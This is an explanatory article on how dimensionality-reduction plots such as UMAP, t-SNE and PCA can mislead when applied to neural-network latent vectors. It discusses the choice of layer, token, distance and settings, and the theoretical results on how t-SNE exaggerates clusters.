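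The count measures mismatches between method and task, not wrong conclusions, so it could include papers that checked their findings some other way. It also depends on the judgement of two coders, whose initial agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They settled their differences by discussion. They had to judge each method by name alone because nearly all the papers omitted their settings.

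About 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Some of the others cited the 2018 UMAP paper as evidence that UMAP preserves global structure, a claim that Jeon and colleagues say is not always correct. One paper called t-SNE stable because its optimisation is non-convex, but non-convexity is what allows different starting positions to produce different plots.

Interviews with 12 researchers who use such plots suggest how this happens. Eight had tuned the settings by hand to get a picture that was easy to interpret or attractive, with well-separated groups, and four said they did so without understanding what the settings do. Three chose UMAP because they feared reviewers would object to anything else. One said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification". Two had asked ChatGPT, which suggested t-SNE, UMAP and PCA.

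Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight specialists in projection methods. Five partly blamed the software, because t-SNE and UMAP have polished, well-maintained libraries, while people who want to try something else struggle to find code that runs. Visual analytics may also rely unusually heavily on these two methods. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use simple linear projections such as PCA much more often.

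densMAP, which Narayan, Berger and Cho published in 2021, suits questions about density. It adds a term to UMAP's objective that favours spreading points out where the data are spread out, so a loose group forms a larger island than a tight group with the same number of points. Jeon and colleagues recommend densMAP for tasks that involve both neighbours and density, since it preserves neighbours about as well as similar methods. The umap-learn package includes it as an option.

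### Six methods on text and on brain cells

De Bodt and colleagues ran six methods on the same data with mostly default settings, so their results can be used to check these recommendations. The methods were PCA, MDS, t-SNE, UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps (the spectral layout that UMAP starts from) and PHATE. PHATE treats two points as close if random walks from them along the neighbour graph tend to reach the same places, and uses MDS to plot the points from the resulting distances.

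The two datasets were the 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs and a set of 23,800 cells from the mouse cortex, with each cell described by the activity of its genes. The local measure in the table is neighbour preservation, here for each point's 10 nearest neighbours. The global measure is the correlation between distances in the data and distances in the picture.

| Method | Neighbours kept, text | Distance correlation, text | Neighbours kept, cells | Distance correlation, cells |
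|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0% | 0.32 | 2% | 0.92 |
| MDS | 0% | 0.63 | 4% | 0.88 |
| Laplacian eigenmaps | 1% | 0.18 | 11% | 0.25 |
| PHATE | 2% | 0.14 | 19% | 0.34 |
| t-SNE | 26% | 0.27 | 46% | 0.45 |
| UMAP | 8% | 0.23 | 25% | 0.53 |

The results on the brain cells fit the advice well. PCA and MDS showed three broad classes: excitatory neurons, inhibitory neurons and non-neuronal cells. UMAP and t-SNE showed about a dozen families of cells but did not show how those families group into the classes, so someone who wanted to see both would need two plots.

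On the text, PCA does both jobs poorly. Its first two components hold only 6.6% of the variance, so the plot keeps the same share of the average squared distance between two paragraphs. Typical distances shrink to about a quarter of their original length, and paragraphs that differ only in the other 766 components land on the same spot.

A simplified example suggests why language-model vectors behave like this. Suppose the paragraphs fall into 100 equally common topics and each topic shifts the vectors along its own perpendicular direction. The variation between topics is then spread evenly over 99 dimensions, and any two principal components capture about 2% of it. Nearly all the clusters will overlap in a PCA plot, even though all 100 can be distinct in the full space. UMAP avoids this because it uses only each paragraph's list of neighbours, nearly all of which share its topic.

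For the cells, the first two components account for 49.1% of the variance. That figure is slightly too high for a fair comparison with the text, because the researchers had already reduced the cell data to 50 components, which kept 62.6% of the variance in the original 3,000 genes. As a share of the variance in all 3,000 genes, the figure is about 31%, which is still nearly five times the share for the text.

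MDS has by far the best distance correlation on the text data, yet de Bodt and colleagues found that its plot lacked useful structure. The distances in the data are nearly equal, so a plot that preserves them shows little. A good score on a global measure therefore doesn't guarantee an informative plot.

The choice of global measure also matters. De Bodt and colleagues computed σ-distortion as well, which divides each distance in the picture by the true distance and reports how much that ratio varies (lower is better). On the cells, PCA scored 0.34, UMAP 0.20 and MDS 0.13. On all four datasets in the review, MDS was best and UMAP beat PCA, sometimes narrowly. PCA puts distances in roughly the right order when its two components hold much of the variance, but it shrinks some distances far more than others. Using PCA for distances is therefore only a rule of thumb, and it often fails for latent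 vectors. Jeon and colleagues warn that their pairing of methods and tasks is not universally valid.

The published Wikipedia pictures also make UMAP look better than the numbers do. De Bodt and colleagues coloured them by running a clustering algorithm on the UMAP plot, so the UMAP islands were bound to have clean colours. They warn that these clusters only label what is visible in that plot. t-SNE placed the dots separately, so its agreement with UMAP is better evidence that the topics are there. It also kept three times as many neighbours as UMAP and divided topics more finely, for example into individual countries.

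PHATE and Laplacian eigenmaps produced plots of the text that were hard to interpret, probably because the paragraphs don't form long continuous strands. Both methods work better on data with such strands, such as cells from growing brain organoids, where they recovered the order of development. The best method therefore depends partly on the shape of the data, which the researcher doesn't yet know, and this is a good reason to draw more than one plot.

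### The charge that the plots are specious

These distortions have caused a public dispute in single-cell biology, where plots like the one of the cortex cells are very common. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that the distortions, together with inconsistent practices, make the plots "counter-productive" for exploring biological data. They prefer that researchers start from a hypothesis and design projections around it.

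Equidistant points show how large the distortion can be. In 2,304 dimensions, up to 2,305 points can all be equally far apart, but on a page only three can. By the same packing argument as before, any two-dimensional plot of n equidistant points makes the longest distance at least √n − 1 times the shortest. For 2,305 points, that ratio is at least 47, when it should be 1. Points in high-dimensional data are often nearly equidistant, and no choice of method or settings can avoid this distortion.

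Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, respond to the stronger charge that such plots are as arbitrary as forcing the data into the shape of an elephant. They accept that t-SNE and UMAP don't preserve high-dimensional distances, but argue that the critics' conclusion rests on inadequate measures of quality. They instead measure how well the plots preserve neighbours and classes, and conclude that the plots can provide biologically relevant information.

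The figures for the cortex cells support the reply on this point. An arbitrary arrangement of 23,800 dots would keep about 0.04% of each cell's 10 nearest neighbours. UMAP kept 25%, around 600 times as many. On the Wikipedia paragraphs it kept only 8%, but that is nearly 4,000 times the chance level. (Kobak is an author of both the reply and the review that supplies these figures, though the calculation is simple enough for anyone to repeat.)

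None of this makes the distances reliable. A UMAP plot can be far from arbitrary and still replace three out of four neighbours, and having the right cells in two islands doesn't make the gap between them more trustworthy. The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. They mostly disagree about whether people can look at such a plot without reading distances into it, and the interviews by Jeon and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they can. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, takes a middle position, calling UMAP a powerful tool for exploration that easily misleads people who don't understand how it works.

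Chari and Pachter prefer to start from a hypothesis, and that approach also applies to neural networks. A researcher who already has a variable in mind can test for it in the latent space without UMAP. UMAP is most useful before anyone knows which variables might group the vectors.

### Matching the question to a plot

| Question about the latent vectors | What to draw | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do they form groups, and what do the members share? | UMAP and t-SNE, side by side | Both keep enough neighbours to bring members of a group together, and t-SNE shows finer groups |
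| Which inputs are most similar to this one? | A list of nearest neighbours from the latent space, with t-SNE for an overview | UMAP replaced 75% to 92% of the 10 nearest neighbours in the two datasets above |
| Which inputs are unusual? | A histogram of each vector's distance to its nearest neighbours, then UMAP coloured by that distance | UMAP can place a remote vector next to a group |
| Which groups are far apart? | A table or heat map of distances between groups, or MDS | Gaps between UMAP islands don't measure distance |
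| Are two labelled classes separate? | PCA or MDS, next to UMAP | UMAP shows mixing well but exaggerates separation |
| Does one group vary more than another? | densMAP | UMAP evens out density |
| Do the vectors follow a continuous path? | PHATE or Laplacian eigenmaps, next to UMAP | UMAP tends to break continuous paths into islands |
| Do a few directions account for most of the variation? | PCA, with the share of variance on each axis | PCA's axes are real directions in the latent space, and UMAP's are not |
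| Do the vectors encode a particular variable? | No projection is needed; train a probe | The variable may account for too little of the distance between vectors to affect who is whose neighbour |

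## Choosing the vectors, the distance and the settings

Before running UMAP, a researcher chooses which layer and token to take the vectors from, which inputs to use and how to measure distance. These choices can change the plot as much as UMAP's own settings do.

### Which layer

The choice of layer can determine which variable a plot shows. *The Shape of Addition* plotted the vectors from which Qwen3-4B produces one digit of the answer when adding three ten-digit numbers. In layers 1 to 23, the dots formed ten large groups, one for each value of the digit the model had just written. Each contained ten smaller groups, for which the paper has no full explanation yet. A plot of layer 20 alone would therefore show clear clusters but nothing about how the model adds. At layer 24, the groups collapsed into a single ellipse, which later split into curves that each correspond to one sum of the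 digits in the current column. Probes for the current digit scored close to chance before layer 24 and then improved suddenly.

*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) shows something similar for language. It plots every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct with UMAP, using the same problems in several languages, and the languages become increasingly mixed in the intermediate layers. A plot of a middle layer alone isn't enough to conclude that the model has discarded the language of the text, because the language may account for too little of the distance between vectors there to affect the plot.

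Choosing the layer by a formula can also go wrong. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) picks the layer where the centres of true and hallucinated answers lie furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. For Llama-3.1-8B this rule chose block 32 on one dataset, block 12 on another and block 0 on a third. At block 0 the vectors mostly reflect which words are present, and the two classes overlapped heavily in the plots. According to the paper, the layer where a probe performs best is more informative. If no particular variable is of interest, plotting an early, a middle and a late layer is safer.

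It also matters where in a layer the vectors come from. In the UMAP plots by Ning and colleagues, the outputs of the attention components, which move information between tokens, fell in different regions from the outputs of the feed-forward components, which process each token separately. A plot that mixes the two will therefore have clusters unrelated to the inputs.

### Which token, or an average

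To study what a model is about to write, one usually takes the vector at the last token before the output, because it can contain information from all the earlier tokens. *The Shape of Addition* uses the vector that produces the fifth digit of the answer, and other middle digits gave similar results. To study a word inside a sentence, one would take the vector at the word's last token, since it is the first that can reflect the whole word.

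The first token's vector is usually a poor choice to plot. If every input begins with the same start marker, that marker's vector is the same for all of them, because nothing comes before it. This vector can also be extremely long. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how a few tokens acquire enormous values in a few dimensions. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, these values appear in layer 7 and stay until the last two layers cancel them. Ning and colleagues found long first-token vectors in LLaMa even when the first token was an ordinary word. They often left this token out, because a few such vectors can hide the structure among the others.

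Averaging over all tokens works better for properties spread over a whole text, such as topic or tone, than for a property of a single word. In a sentence of 20 tokens, that word's vector has a weight of only one twentieth in the average.

Including the first token in the average can also produce a smooth gradient that reflects only sentence length. Suppose the first token's vector has a magnitude of 1,000 and is nearly the same in every sentence. It then adds a vector of magnitude 50 to the average for a 20-token sentence, but only 25 for a 40-token sentence. Colouring the dots by sentence length would reveal the effect, and leaving the first token out of the average would remove it.

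### Which inputs

Suppose a network encodes a quantity v, which runs from 0 to 100, along a straight line. Each latent vector is the sum of a fixed vector, v times a fixed unit vector, and random noise with a typical size of 0.5. A researcher tests 200 inputs at each of the values 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100.

Two vectors with the same v are usually less than 1 apart, while vectors with different v are about 25 or more apart. Each vector has 199 others with the same v, so all of its 15 nearest neighbours come from its own group. The neighbour graph therefore has five disconnected pieces, which appear as five islands in the UMAP plot.

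Now suppose the researcher spreads the 1,000 inputs evenly from 0 to 100. Neighbouring values are 0.1 apart, which is less than the noise, so each vector has neighbours with slightly lower and slightly higher v. The links form an unbroken chain, and the plot shows a single strip. The encoding is the same in both cases, but the choice of inputs would lead a reader to infer five categories from the first plot and a continuous quantity from the second.

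If the islands match the values or templates the researcher chose, they may only reflect that choice. The researcher can test this by adding inputs between the tested values and seeing whether the gaps fill. Changing a UMAP setting instead is inconvenient, since n_neighbors would have to exceed 200 before any link could cross from one group to the next.

Differences in wording can create islands in the same way. If half the prompts are questions and half are statements, the plot may split into questions and statements even if the researcher meant to study something else. Torres-Gomez, Suárez-Pérez and colleagues avoid a similar problem in astronomy in *Quality Assessment of Spectroscopic Data Reduction Pipelines Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They look for faulty measurements among 58 million spectra from DESI, a survey of galaxies, stars and quasars. They fit a separate UMAP for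 each of 14,199 telescope pointings, partly to reduce computation and partly because a single map would mix differences between objects with differences between nights. With a language model, researchers can use a single prompt template, or use several and colour the dots by template.

### Euclidean or cosine distance

Euclidean (straight-line) distance depends on both the direction and the length of the vectors. Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, ignores length. For vectors of length 1 the two are related by

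‖x − y‖² = 2(1 − cos θ)

so using cosine distance gives the same neighbours as first scaling every vector to length 1 and then using Euclidean distance.

Ning and colleagues chose cosine distance because many properties seem to correspond to directions in the latent space. Cosine distance also keeps vector length from dominating a plot that combines several layers. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) measured an average vector length of about 940 at layer 0 and 42,900 at the last layer of a 46-layer Gemma model. The Euclidean distance between two vectors of these lengths is at least 41,960, whatever they encode, so a Euclidean plot of all layers would mostly sort the vectors by layer.

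Cosine distance ignores vector length, so it fails when length encodes the variable of interest. If the line in the example above starts at the origin, the vectors for v = 25 and v = 100 point in the same direction, so their cosine distance is zero apart from noise. Colouring a Euclidean plot by vector length is a simple way to check whether length explains the main pattern. If it does, the researcher has to decide whether length is a nuisance or a finding.

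### A few very large dimensions

Differences in scale can still distort cosine distance, because one coordinate can be far larger than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied this in four early language models with 768-dimensional vectors. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

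The other 767 coordinates together have a typical length of 0.77 × √767, or about 21. Two vectors that agree only in the large coordinate therefore have a cosine of about

180² / (180² + 21²) ≈ 0.99

Nearly every pair of tokens looks almost identical by this measure. That is not a problem for UMAP in itself. If the large coordinate has the same value c in every vector and the remaining parts x and y both have length r, the cosine distance is

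‖x − y‖² / 2(c² + r²)

The constant c shrinks all distances by the same factor, which leaves the neighbours unchanged, and UMAP's weights don't depend on such a factor.

The large coordinate does harm when it varies between inputs, because it can then determine which vectors are neighbours. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by removing the coordinate that contributed most to the cosine and recalculating the similarities. The new values explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones in XLNet's last layer, and 5% in layer 11 of BERT. They also found that the dimensions that dominated similarity were not those that mattered most for the models' predictions.

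Some recent models have the same problem. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) extracted a direction for negation in each of four languages. In Gemma-3-4B, a single dimension held 86% to 93% of each direction's squared length, and the average cosine between languages was 0.96. Setting that dimension to zero lowered the average cosine to 0.64. The researchers also used the directions to add or remove negation in the model's translations, and removing the dimension changed the success rate by only 0.4 percentage points on average. The Qwen and Llama models in the study had no comparable dimension, so each model needs its own check.

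You can check this by calculating the variance of each coordinate. The average squared Euclidean distance between two vectors is twice the sum of these variances, so a coordinate with 80% of the variance supplies 80% of that average. Disagreement with other models is another warning sign. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared the cosine distances between emotions across 12 models. The distances in Gemma-3 1B base had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.25 with those in the other models, including 0.19 with its own instruction-tuned version. The base model's vectors point in nearly the same direction, and the paper concludes that noise dominates the small differences between them.

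Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This made the models' word similarities agree better with human judgements. But it also gives every coordinate equal weight, which amplifies those that hold mostly noise. Setting the one large dimension to zero is a smaller change.

How to preprocess the vectors depends on the purpose. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used vectors that describe how parts of a small language model respond to changes in its training data. They standardised each column and then subtracted each row's mean, because a component common to all the vectors would otherwise have dominated the distances. Torres-Gomez and colleagues left their spectra unnormalised because the faults they were looking for included odd jumps and noise that normalising might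 remove.

### Reducing with PCA first

Many researchers reduce the vectors with PCA before running UMAP, to save memory and time or to remove noise. Ning and colleagues reduced LLaMa vectors from 4,096 dimensions to 512 and saw little effect on their results. De Bodt and colleagues warn that this step can change the plot, especially if it discards much of the variance.

When some values in the vectors are very large, the common rule of keeping enough principal components to explain 90% of the variance might leave only two components and lose nearly everything else. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that a single direction dominates the whole set of vectors when the first token's vector is much longer than the others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found layers like this in models such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose largest values reach about 8,000. In the middle layers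 of such models, one or two components explained 50% to 90% of the variance, while models without such large values needed hundreds.

It is better to deal with the large values before running PCA. One can then compare each vector's 15 nearest neighbours before and after the reduction. If many have changed, the reduction was too severe.

### n_neighbors and min_dist

A small n_neighbors gives a graph of short links that easily breaks into pieces. A large one connects more distant regions and shows the broader arrangement, but it can merge small groups. Suppose the data contain 100 well-separated categories with ten inputs each. At the default of 15, each input has 14 neighbours other than itself. Only nine can come from its own category, so at least five must come from other categories, however distant. So n_neighbors should be smaller than the smallest group one hopes to find.

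A min_dist near 0 makes islands stand out, while a value near 1 makes it easier to see how a colour changes within an island.

Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller (2026), in *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction*, tested a grid of both settings on five nested hollow spheres with 552 points each. No combination showed the nesting, whereas PCA showed concentric rings. In the worst corner of the grid, the spheres broke into several pieces. Raising n_neighbors lined the spheres up in order, with the innermost at one end. In the opposite corner, some adjacent spheres partly merged.

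They ranked the plots with a measure of their own. It takes a point in one class and two points in another, and compares the angle θ between those two points, as seen from the first, in the data and in the picture. The score is the average of

(cos θ_data − cos θ_picture)²

and lower is better. The best-scoring UMAP plots were the ones in which neighbouring spheres partly merged. The silhouette score gave a very different verdict. Among the methods Gunaratne and colleagues compared on these data, it ranked UMAP best, although UMAP had turned the nested spheres into separate blobs. A researcher who tunes the settings for the highest silhouette score may therefore end up with a more misleading plot.

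The angle measure still needs class labels. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids labels by choosing n_neighbors, from 3 to 12, to maximise trustworthiness. This score falls when dots are close in the picture but their vectors are not close in the data. It measures only local accuracy, so it doesn't help much with judging the overall arrangement. The paper also chose n_neighbors separately for each layer, so two layers' plots could differ because of this setting rather than the model. Comparing layers requires using the same settings for all of them.

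De Bodt and colleagues recommend varying n_neighbors deliberately and leaving technical settings such as those of the optimiser at their defaults.

### Starting layouts and random seeds

The default spectral initialization is usually better than random positions because it arranges the islands based on the graph. Fixing the random seed makes a plot reproducible but not more accurate, so it is also worth checking whether a pattern appears with other seeds.

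Ning and colleagues ran their LLaMa plot six times, and attention outputs separated from feed-forward outputs every time. In three of the runs, a few distant dots compressed everything else into a smaller area, severely in one case. The plots used cosine distance, which ignores vector length, so unusually long vectors were not the cause. When a plot looks like one dense blob with a few specks at the edges, zooming in on the blob or rerunning is worth trying before changing any settings.

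### Comparing layers and adding new inputs

Separate UMAP plots of each layer are hard to compare because their orientations are unrelated. Aligned UMAP lays out the layers together and penalises large movements of a dot from one layer to the next, so readers can follow an input through the network. However, the method itself creates some of the continuity between the plots, and the alignment can also tear a continuous shape apart, as it did in *The Shape of Addition*. Running UMAP separately on any layer where something seems to change will show whether the alignment is responsible.

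Ordinary UMAP finds positions for the vectors it is fitted on but doesn't produce a formula for adding new ones to the plot. The software can still place a new vector near its neighbours among the old ones. Ning and colleagues used this to fit UMAP on 100,000 vectors and then plot 500,000 different ones. Parametric UMAP instead trains a small neural network to turn a latent vector into a position. This makes adding inputs fast and keeps the map fixed, which is useful for following a model during training. But de Bodt and colleagues note that researchers have only recently begun to study systematically how such networks affect the layout.

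With either approach, an input unlike anything in the original sample still gets a position on the map, possibly in the middle of a cluster. Its distance to its nearest neighbour in the latent space shows whether it belongs there.

### Giving UMAP the labels

UMAP can also take class labels as input. By default, supervised UMAP in umap-learn cuts the weight of links between points with different labels by about 99%, then lays out the graph as usual.

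Separation in a supervised UMAP plot is no evidence that the network encodes the labels, because even random labels tend to produce it. If a coin toss labels each vector A or B, about half of each vector's neighbours share its label. Supervised UMAP keeps those links at full strength but removes nearly all the attraction between A and B, so the two sets tend to drift apart on the plot. Shuffling the labels and running UMAP again shows how much separation the method produces by itself.

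Supervised UMAP can still be useful for display. In *DISSeCT*, Fayat, Sarraudy and colleagues (2025) recorded rats' head movements and divided them into 44,322 short segments. They found 48 clusters using 30 principal components, without UMAP, and then gave UMAP the cluster labels to make the result easier to read. The evidence for the clusters came from video, which an observer used to label the 100 most typical segments in each cluster. In two thirds of the clusters, more than 80% of those segments showed the same kind of behaviour.

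### Choosing settings by how well known classes separate

A researcher can also use the labels indirectly, by trying many settings and keeping the plot in which the classes separate best. Using that plot as evidence that the network separates the classes is circular. If each setting had a 5% chance of producing a convincing split by accident, and 75 plots were independent, the chance of at least one such split would be 1 − 0.95⁷⁵, or about 98%. Plots of the same data are not independent, so the true chance would be lower, but a search of that size can still produce a convincing split by accident.

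The DESI study used settings from a search of exactly this size. In earlier work, Suárez Pérez had tried five values of n_neighbors, five of min_dist and three distance measures on one night of early survey data. He judged the 75 combinations by eye, looking for plots in which stars, galaxies and quasars each clustered together and odd spectra formed small isolated groups. He chose n_neighbors = 45, min_dist = 1.0 and cosine distance.

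This was a reasonable way to choose, because astronomers already know that stars differ from galaxies. Torres-Gomez and colleagues don't use the plots to show that difference, so they could use the classes to calibrate the method. They then kept the settings fixed for all 14,199 pointings, and the three classes still overlap substantially in their published example.

The team claims that isolated dots often mark faulty spectra. Its search for settings had partly favoured ones that isolate odd spectra, so the plots alone would be weak evidence. The team therefore inspected 391 of the isolated spectra directly and found identifiable faults in 67% of them, whereas the survey's standard checks had flagged only 4%.

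The same approach works for neural networks. Researchers can choose settings using a variable the latent vectors are known to encode, such as the language of the text, and then keep those settings fixed while looking for other variables. They may also pick the clearest plot of a separation they have already established in the latent space, as long as the caption explains how they chose the plot.

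Choosing the settings on half of the inputs and applying them to the other half is a weaker safeguard. It guards against gaps that appear in the first half by chance, but not against settings that exaggerate gaps in any sample.

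## Reading islands as categories

An island is a group of dots surrounded by white space. Readers usually take it to mean that the latent vectors behind those dots form a distinct category. For t-SNE, mathematicians have proved that sufficiently well-separated groups in the data appear as separate islands. But t-SNE can also produce separate islands from data with hardly any separation, so the islands don't prove that the data has distinct groups. There is less theory for UMAP, and the evidence is mostly experimental.

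### When groups in the data must become islands

*Stochastic Neighbor Embedding separates well-separated clusters* (Shaham and Steinerberger, 2017) gave an early proof that the best possible layout under SNE, the method from which t-SNE developed, keeps well-separated clusters apart. Software may not find that layout, so later work studied the steps that t-SNE takes.

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed the opening phase, early exaggeration, in which the software multiplies the pull between neighbours by a factor α. They showed that each cluster shrinks exponentially fast until its diameter in the picture is at most

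c·h·(α·S + 1/n)

h is the step size, n is the number of points and c is a constant that seems to be about 10. S is the total affinity, t-SNE's version of link weight, between a point in the cluster and all points outside the cluster. For 10,000 points with h = 1 and S close to zero, the limit on the cluster's width is about 0.001. The dots start in a square 0.02 wide, so the cluster ends up at most a twentieth of that width.

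Linderman and Steinerberger's theorem still allows two clusters to shrink onto the same spot, though they thought this extremely unlikely from a random start. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, ruled this out by tracking the centre of each cluster and proving that the centres stay apart. They count a cluster as fully visible if any two of its dots are at most half as far apart as either is from any dot outside it.

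Their guarantee needs clusters of roughly comparable size in which most distances are about equal. If b is the typical squared distance within a cluster, then

- any two of its points must have a squared distance of at least b/(1 + γ), and each point must have at least 51% of the cluster within a squared distance of b;
- points in different clusters must have a squared distance of at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of the two clusters' b.

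With γ = 0.1 and 10,000 points, the second condition requires distances between clusters to be about 39% longer than typical distances within them.

t-SNE can draw clear islands even when points in different groups are barely further apart than points in the same group. For round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, the centres need to be only about d^(1/4) apart, up to constants and logarithms. In 2,304 dimensions that is about 7, while each cloud has a radius of about 48. Even if the centres were 20 apart, two points from different clouds would typically be only 4% further apart than two points from the same cloud.

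t-SNE can show an island even when two groups share the same centre. Arora and colleagues also studied two Gaussian clouds around the same point, one between 1.5 and 10 times as wide as the other, and proved that t-SNE shows nearly all of the tighter cloud as a visible cluster. Such an island reflects a difference in spread, which a reader could easily mistake for a difference in position.

Yang's proof that UMAP resembles spectral clustering gives no conditions under which clusters must appear as islands. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025) supports a claim closer to the shrinkage result. It tracked one pair of neighbours in datasets of 500 to 5,000 points, and the pair drew together even in a configuration chosen to hinder this. But as with t-SNE, shrinkage alone doesn't prevent clusters from merging. *EmbedOR* (2025) uses a distance measure based on the curvature of the neighbour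 graph. It guarantees that if the data come from well-separated pieces, an SNE-type layout of these distances shows those pieces with high probability. The guarantee doesn't extend to UMAP with ordinary distances.

Clusters with no neighbour links between them in UMAP's graph usually appear as separate islands, though the gap between them may be narrow.

### The same picture from weakly separated data

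Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, asked how much a clustered picture reveals about its data. They measured separation mainly with the silhouette score. For one point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The point's score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score of a dataset is the average over its points.

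Their main theorem shows that, for any dataset divided into groups and any ε between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" dataset of the same size whose silhouette score is ε times as high. t-SNE has exactly the same possible outputs for both datasets at every value of perplexity, its counterpart of n_neighbors. A picture in which two groups are perfectly separated, with a score of 1, can therefore come from data with a score of 0.9 or 0.001.

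The recipe for an impostor is short:

1. Compute the squared distance between every two points.
2. Divide all of these by the largest, multiply by a small number ε, and add 1.
3. Use classical multidimensional scaling to find points with the new squared distances.

Isaac Schoenberg's 1938 theorem guarantees that such points exist, though they may need up to n − 1 dimensions. Suppose the original data have two groups, with distances of 1 within a group and 10 between groups, giving a silhouette score of 0.9. With ε = 0.01, the squared distances become 1.0001 and 1.01, and the score falls to about 0.005. The points are now almost equidistant, but t-SNE draws the same two islands.

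This happens because t-SNE uses only relative affinities. For each point, it computes exp(−d²/2σ²) from the distance d to every other point, then divides by the sum of these values. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(−C/2σ²), which cancels. Multiplying all distances by a constant also has no effect, because t-SNE adjusts σ to match. t-SNE therefore solves the same problem for both datasets.

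Bergam and colleagues built an impostor dataset for 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. Its t-SNE plot looked almost identical to the plot of the real cells, but a heat map of the distances between its points showed far weaker groups.

The impostor dataset still has structure. Every point keeps its neighbours in the same order, so a cell's nearest neighbours are still cells of its own kind. The theorem shows that you can't tell from a t-SNE plot how strongly the groups are separated, but it doesn't show that t-SNE draws groups that are absent from the neighbour relationships.

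Bergam and colleagues also point to a benefit of the same property. Independent noise with variance s² in each of D coordinates adds about 2Ds² to every squared distance. When D is large, this amount is nearly constant, and t-SNE ignores a constant added to every squared distance. In one of their tests, samples from two groups in 250 to 4,000 dimensions gave much the same plot throughout, even as the distances became more uniform. This may help readers who want to know whether similar inputs have something in common, but anyone who wants to know how different two categories are in the latent space should measure that directly.

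### Small changes that redraw the picture

Nearly identical data can also give very different pictures. Bergam and colleagues proved that for any two plots t-SNE could produce from n points, there are two datasets, one for each plot, whose squared distances agree to within any percentage one chooses. Starting with 200 equidistant points, they obtained a range of strikingly different plots by changing the squared distances by no more than about 1%.

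They designed those changes to produce a chosen picture, which ordinary noise would be unlikely to do. But latent vectors in thousands of dimensions can be nearly equidistant. In such data, a systematic difference of 1% between two kinds of input, for example in their formatting, may be enough to create islands.

A single added point can have a similar effect. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE displayed them as two islands. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the islands disappeared, while the PCA plot barely changed.

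Adding the mean as a point is harmful because the mean is closer to most points than they are to each other. In a Gaussian cloud with unit variance in 2,000 dimensions, two random points are about 63 apart, but each is only about 45 from the mean. The mean therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point, and t-SNE shifts much of each point's affinity from its own group to the mean. At a perplexity of 1, all the affinity shifts to the mean. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE then can't distinguish two groups with a silhouette score of 0.42 from a set of equidistant points.

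They saw a similar effect in vectors from RoBERTa, a language model, for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points, each an average of a cluster centre and ten random articles, halved the silhouette score of the articles in the t-SNE plot. Researchers who want to show each class's average vector on a plot should therefore lay out the individual vectors first and add the averages afterwards.

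### Points that are far from everything

t-SNE can't show how remote an outlier is, either. Suppose a finished plot has one dot separated from all the others by an empty strip. Bergam and colleagues divided the width of this strip by the diameter of the rest of the plot, or by 1 if the diameter was smaller. They proved that the ratio can't exceed about 3.27 in a large dataset, no matter how far away the point is in the data. In their experiments it rarely exceeded 0.2.

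t-SNE limits how far out a remote point can sit in the picture. In the data, each point's affinities to the others add up to 1 before t-SNE combines the two directions, so even an extremely remote point has a substantial affinity to something. In the picture, affinity falls with distance. A dot placed too far out would have less affinity there than in the data, and t-SNE would pull it in.

In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA separated most of the frauds from the other records, while t-SNE mixed them together. Adding 1,100 remote points to the BBC articles left the topic clusters intact, but the plot didn't show that those points were remote.

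### How UMAP did in the same tests

The theorems cover only t-SNE, but Bergam and colleagues repeated several experiments with UMAP. UMAP produced qualitatively similar islands for the blood cell data and its impostor dataset, so it exaggerates separation in much the same way. However, the islands were in different positions. UMAP isn't exactly invariant to a shift in squared distances.

As shown earlier, adding a constant to every distance leaves UMAP's graph unchanged, so an exact impostor can be constructed for UMAP. If two groups have distances of about 1 within them and 10 between them, adding 100 to every distance lowers the silhouette score from 0.9 to about 0.08. Schoenberg's theorem again guarantees that points with the new distances exist. Apart from the exceptions for duplicates and for the lower limit on σ, the graph stays the same, and with the same random seed, so does the plot.

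On the 200 nearly equidistant points, UMAP was as unstable as t-SNE. But when one point was added at the mean of 1,000 points from two Gaussian groups, UMAP's plot changed less than t-SNE's, although adding several such points could change the shape of the groups considerably. UMAP's plot probably changed less with one added point because UMAP caps the weight of every link at 1, while t-SNE has no such cap. With 15 neighbours, the weights of the links from each point add up to about 3.9, so the link to the added point receives only about a quarter of the total.

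t-SNE tended to leave outliers at the edge of a cluster, but UMAP often placed them deep inside one, which sometimes made the cluster less clear.

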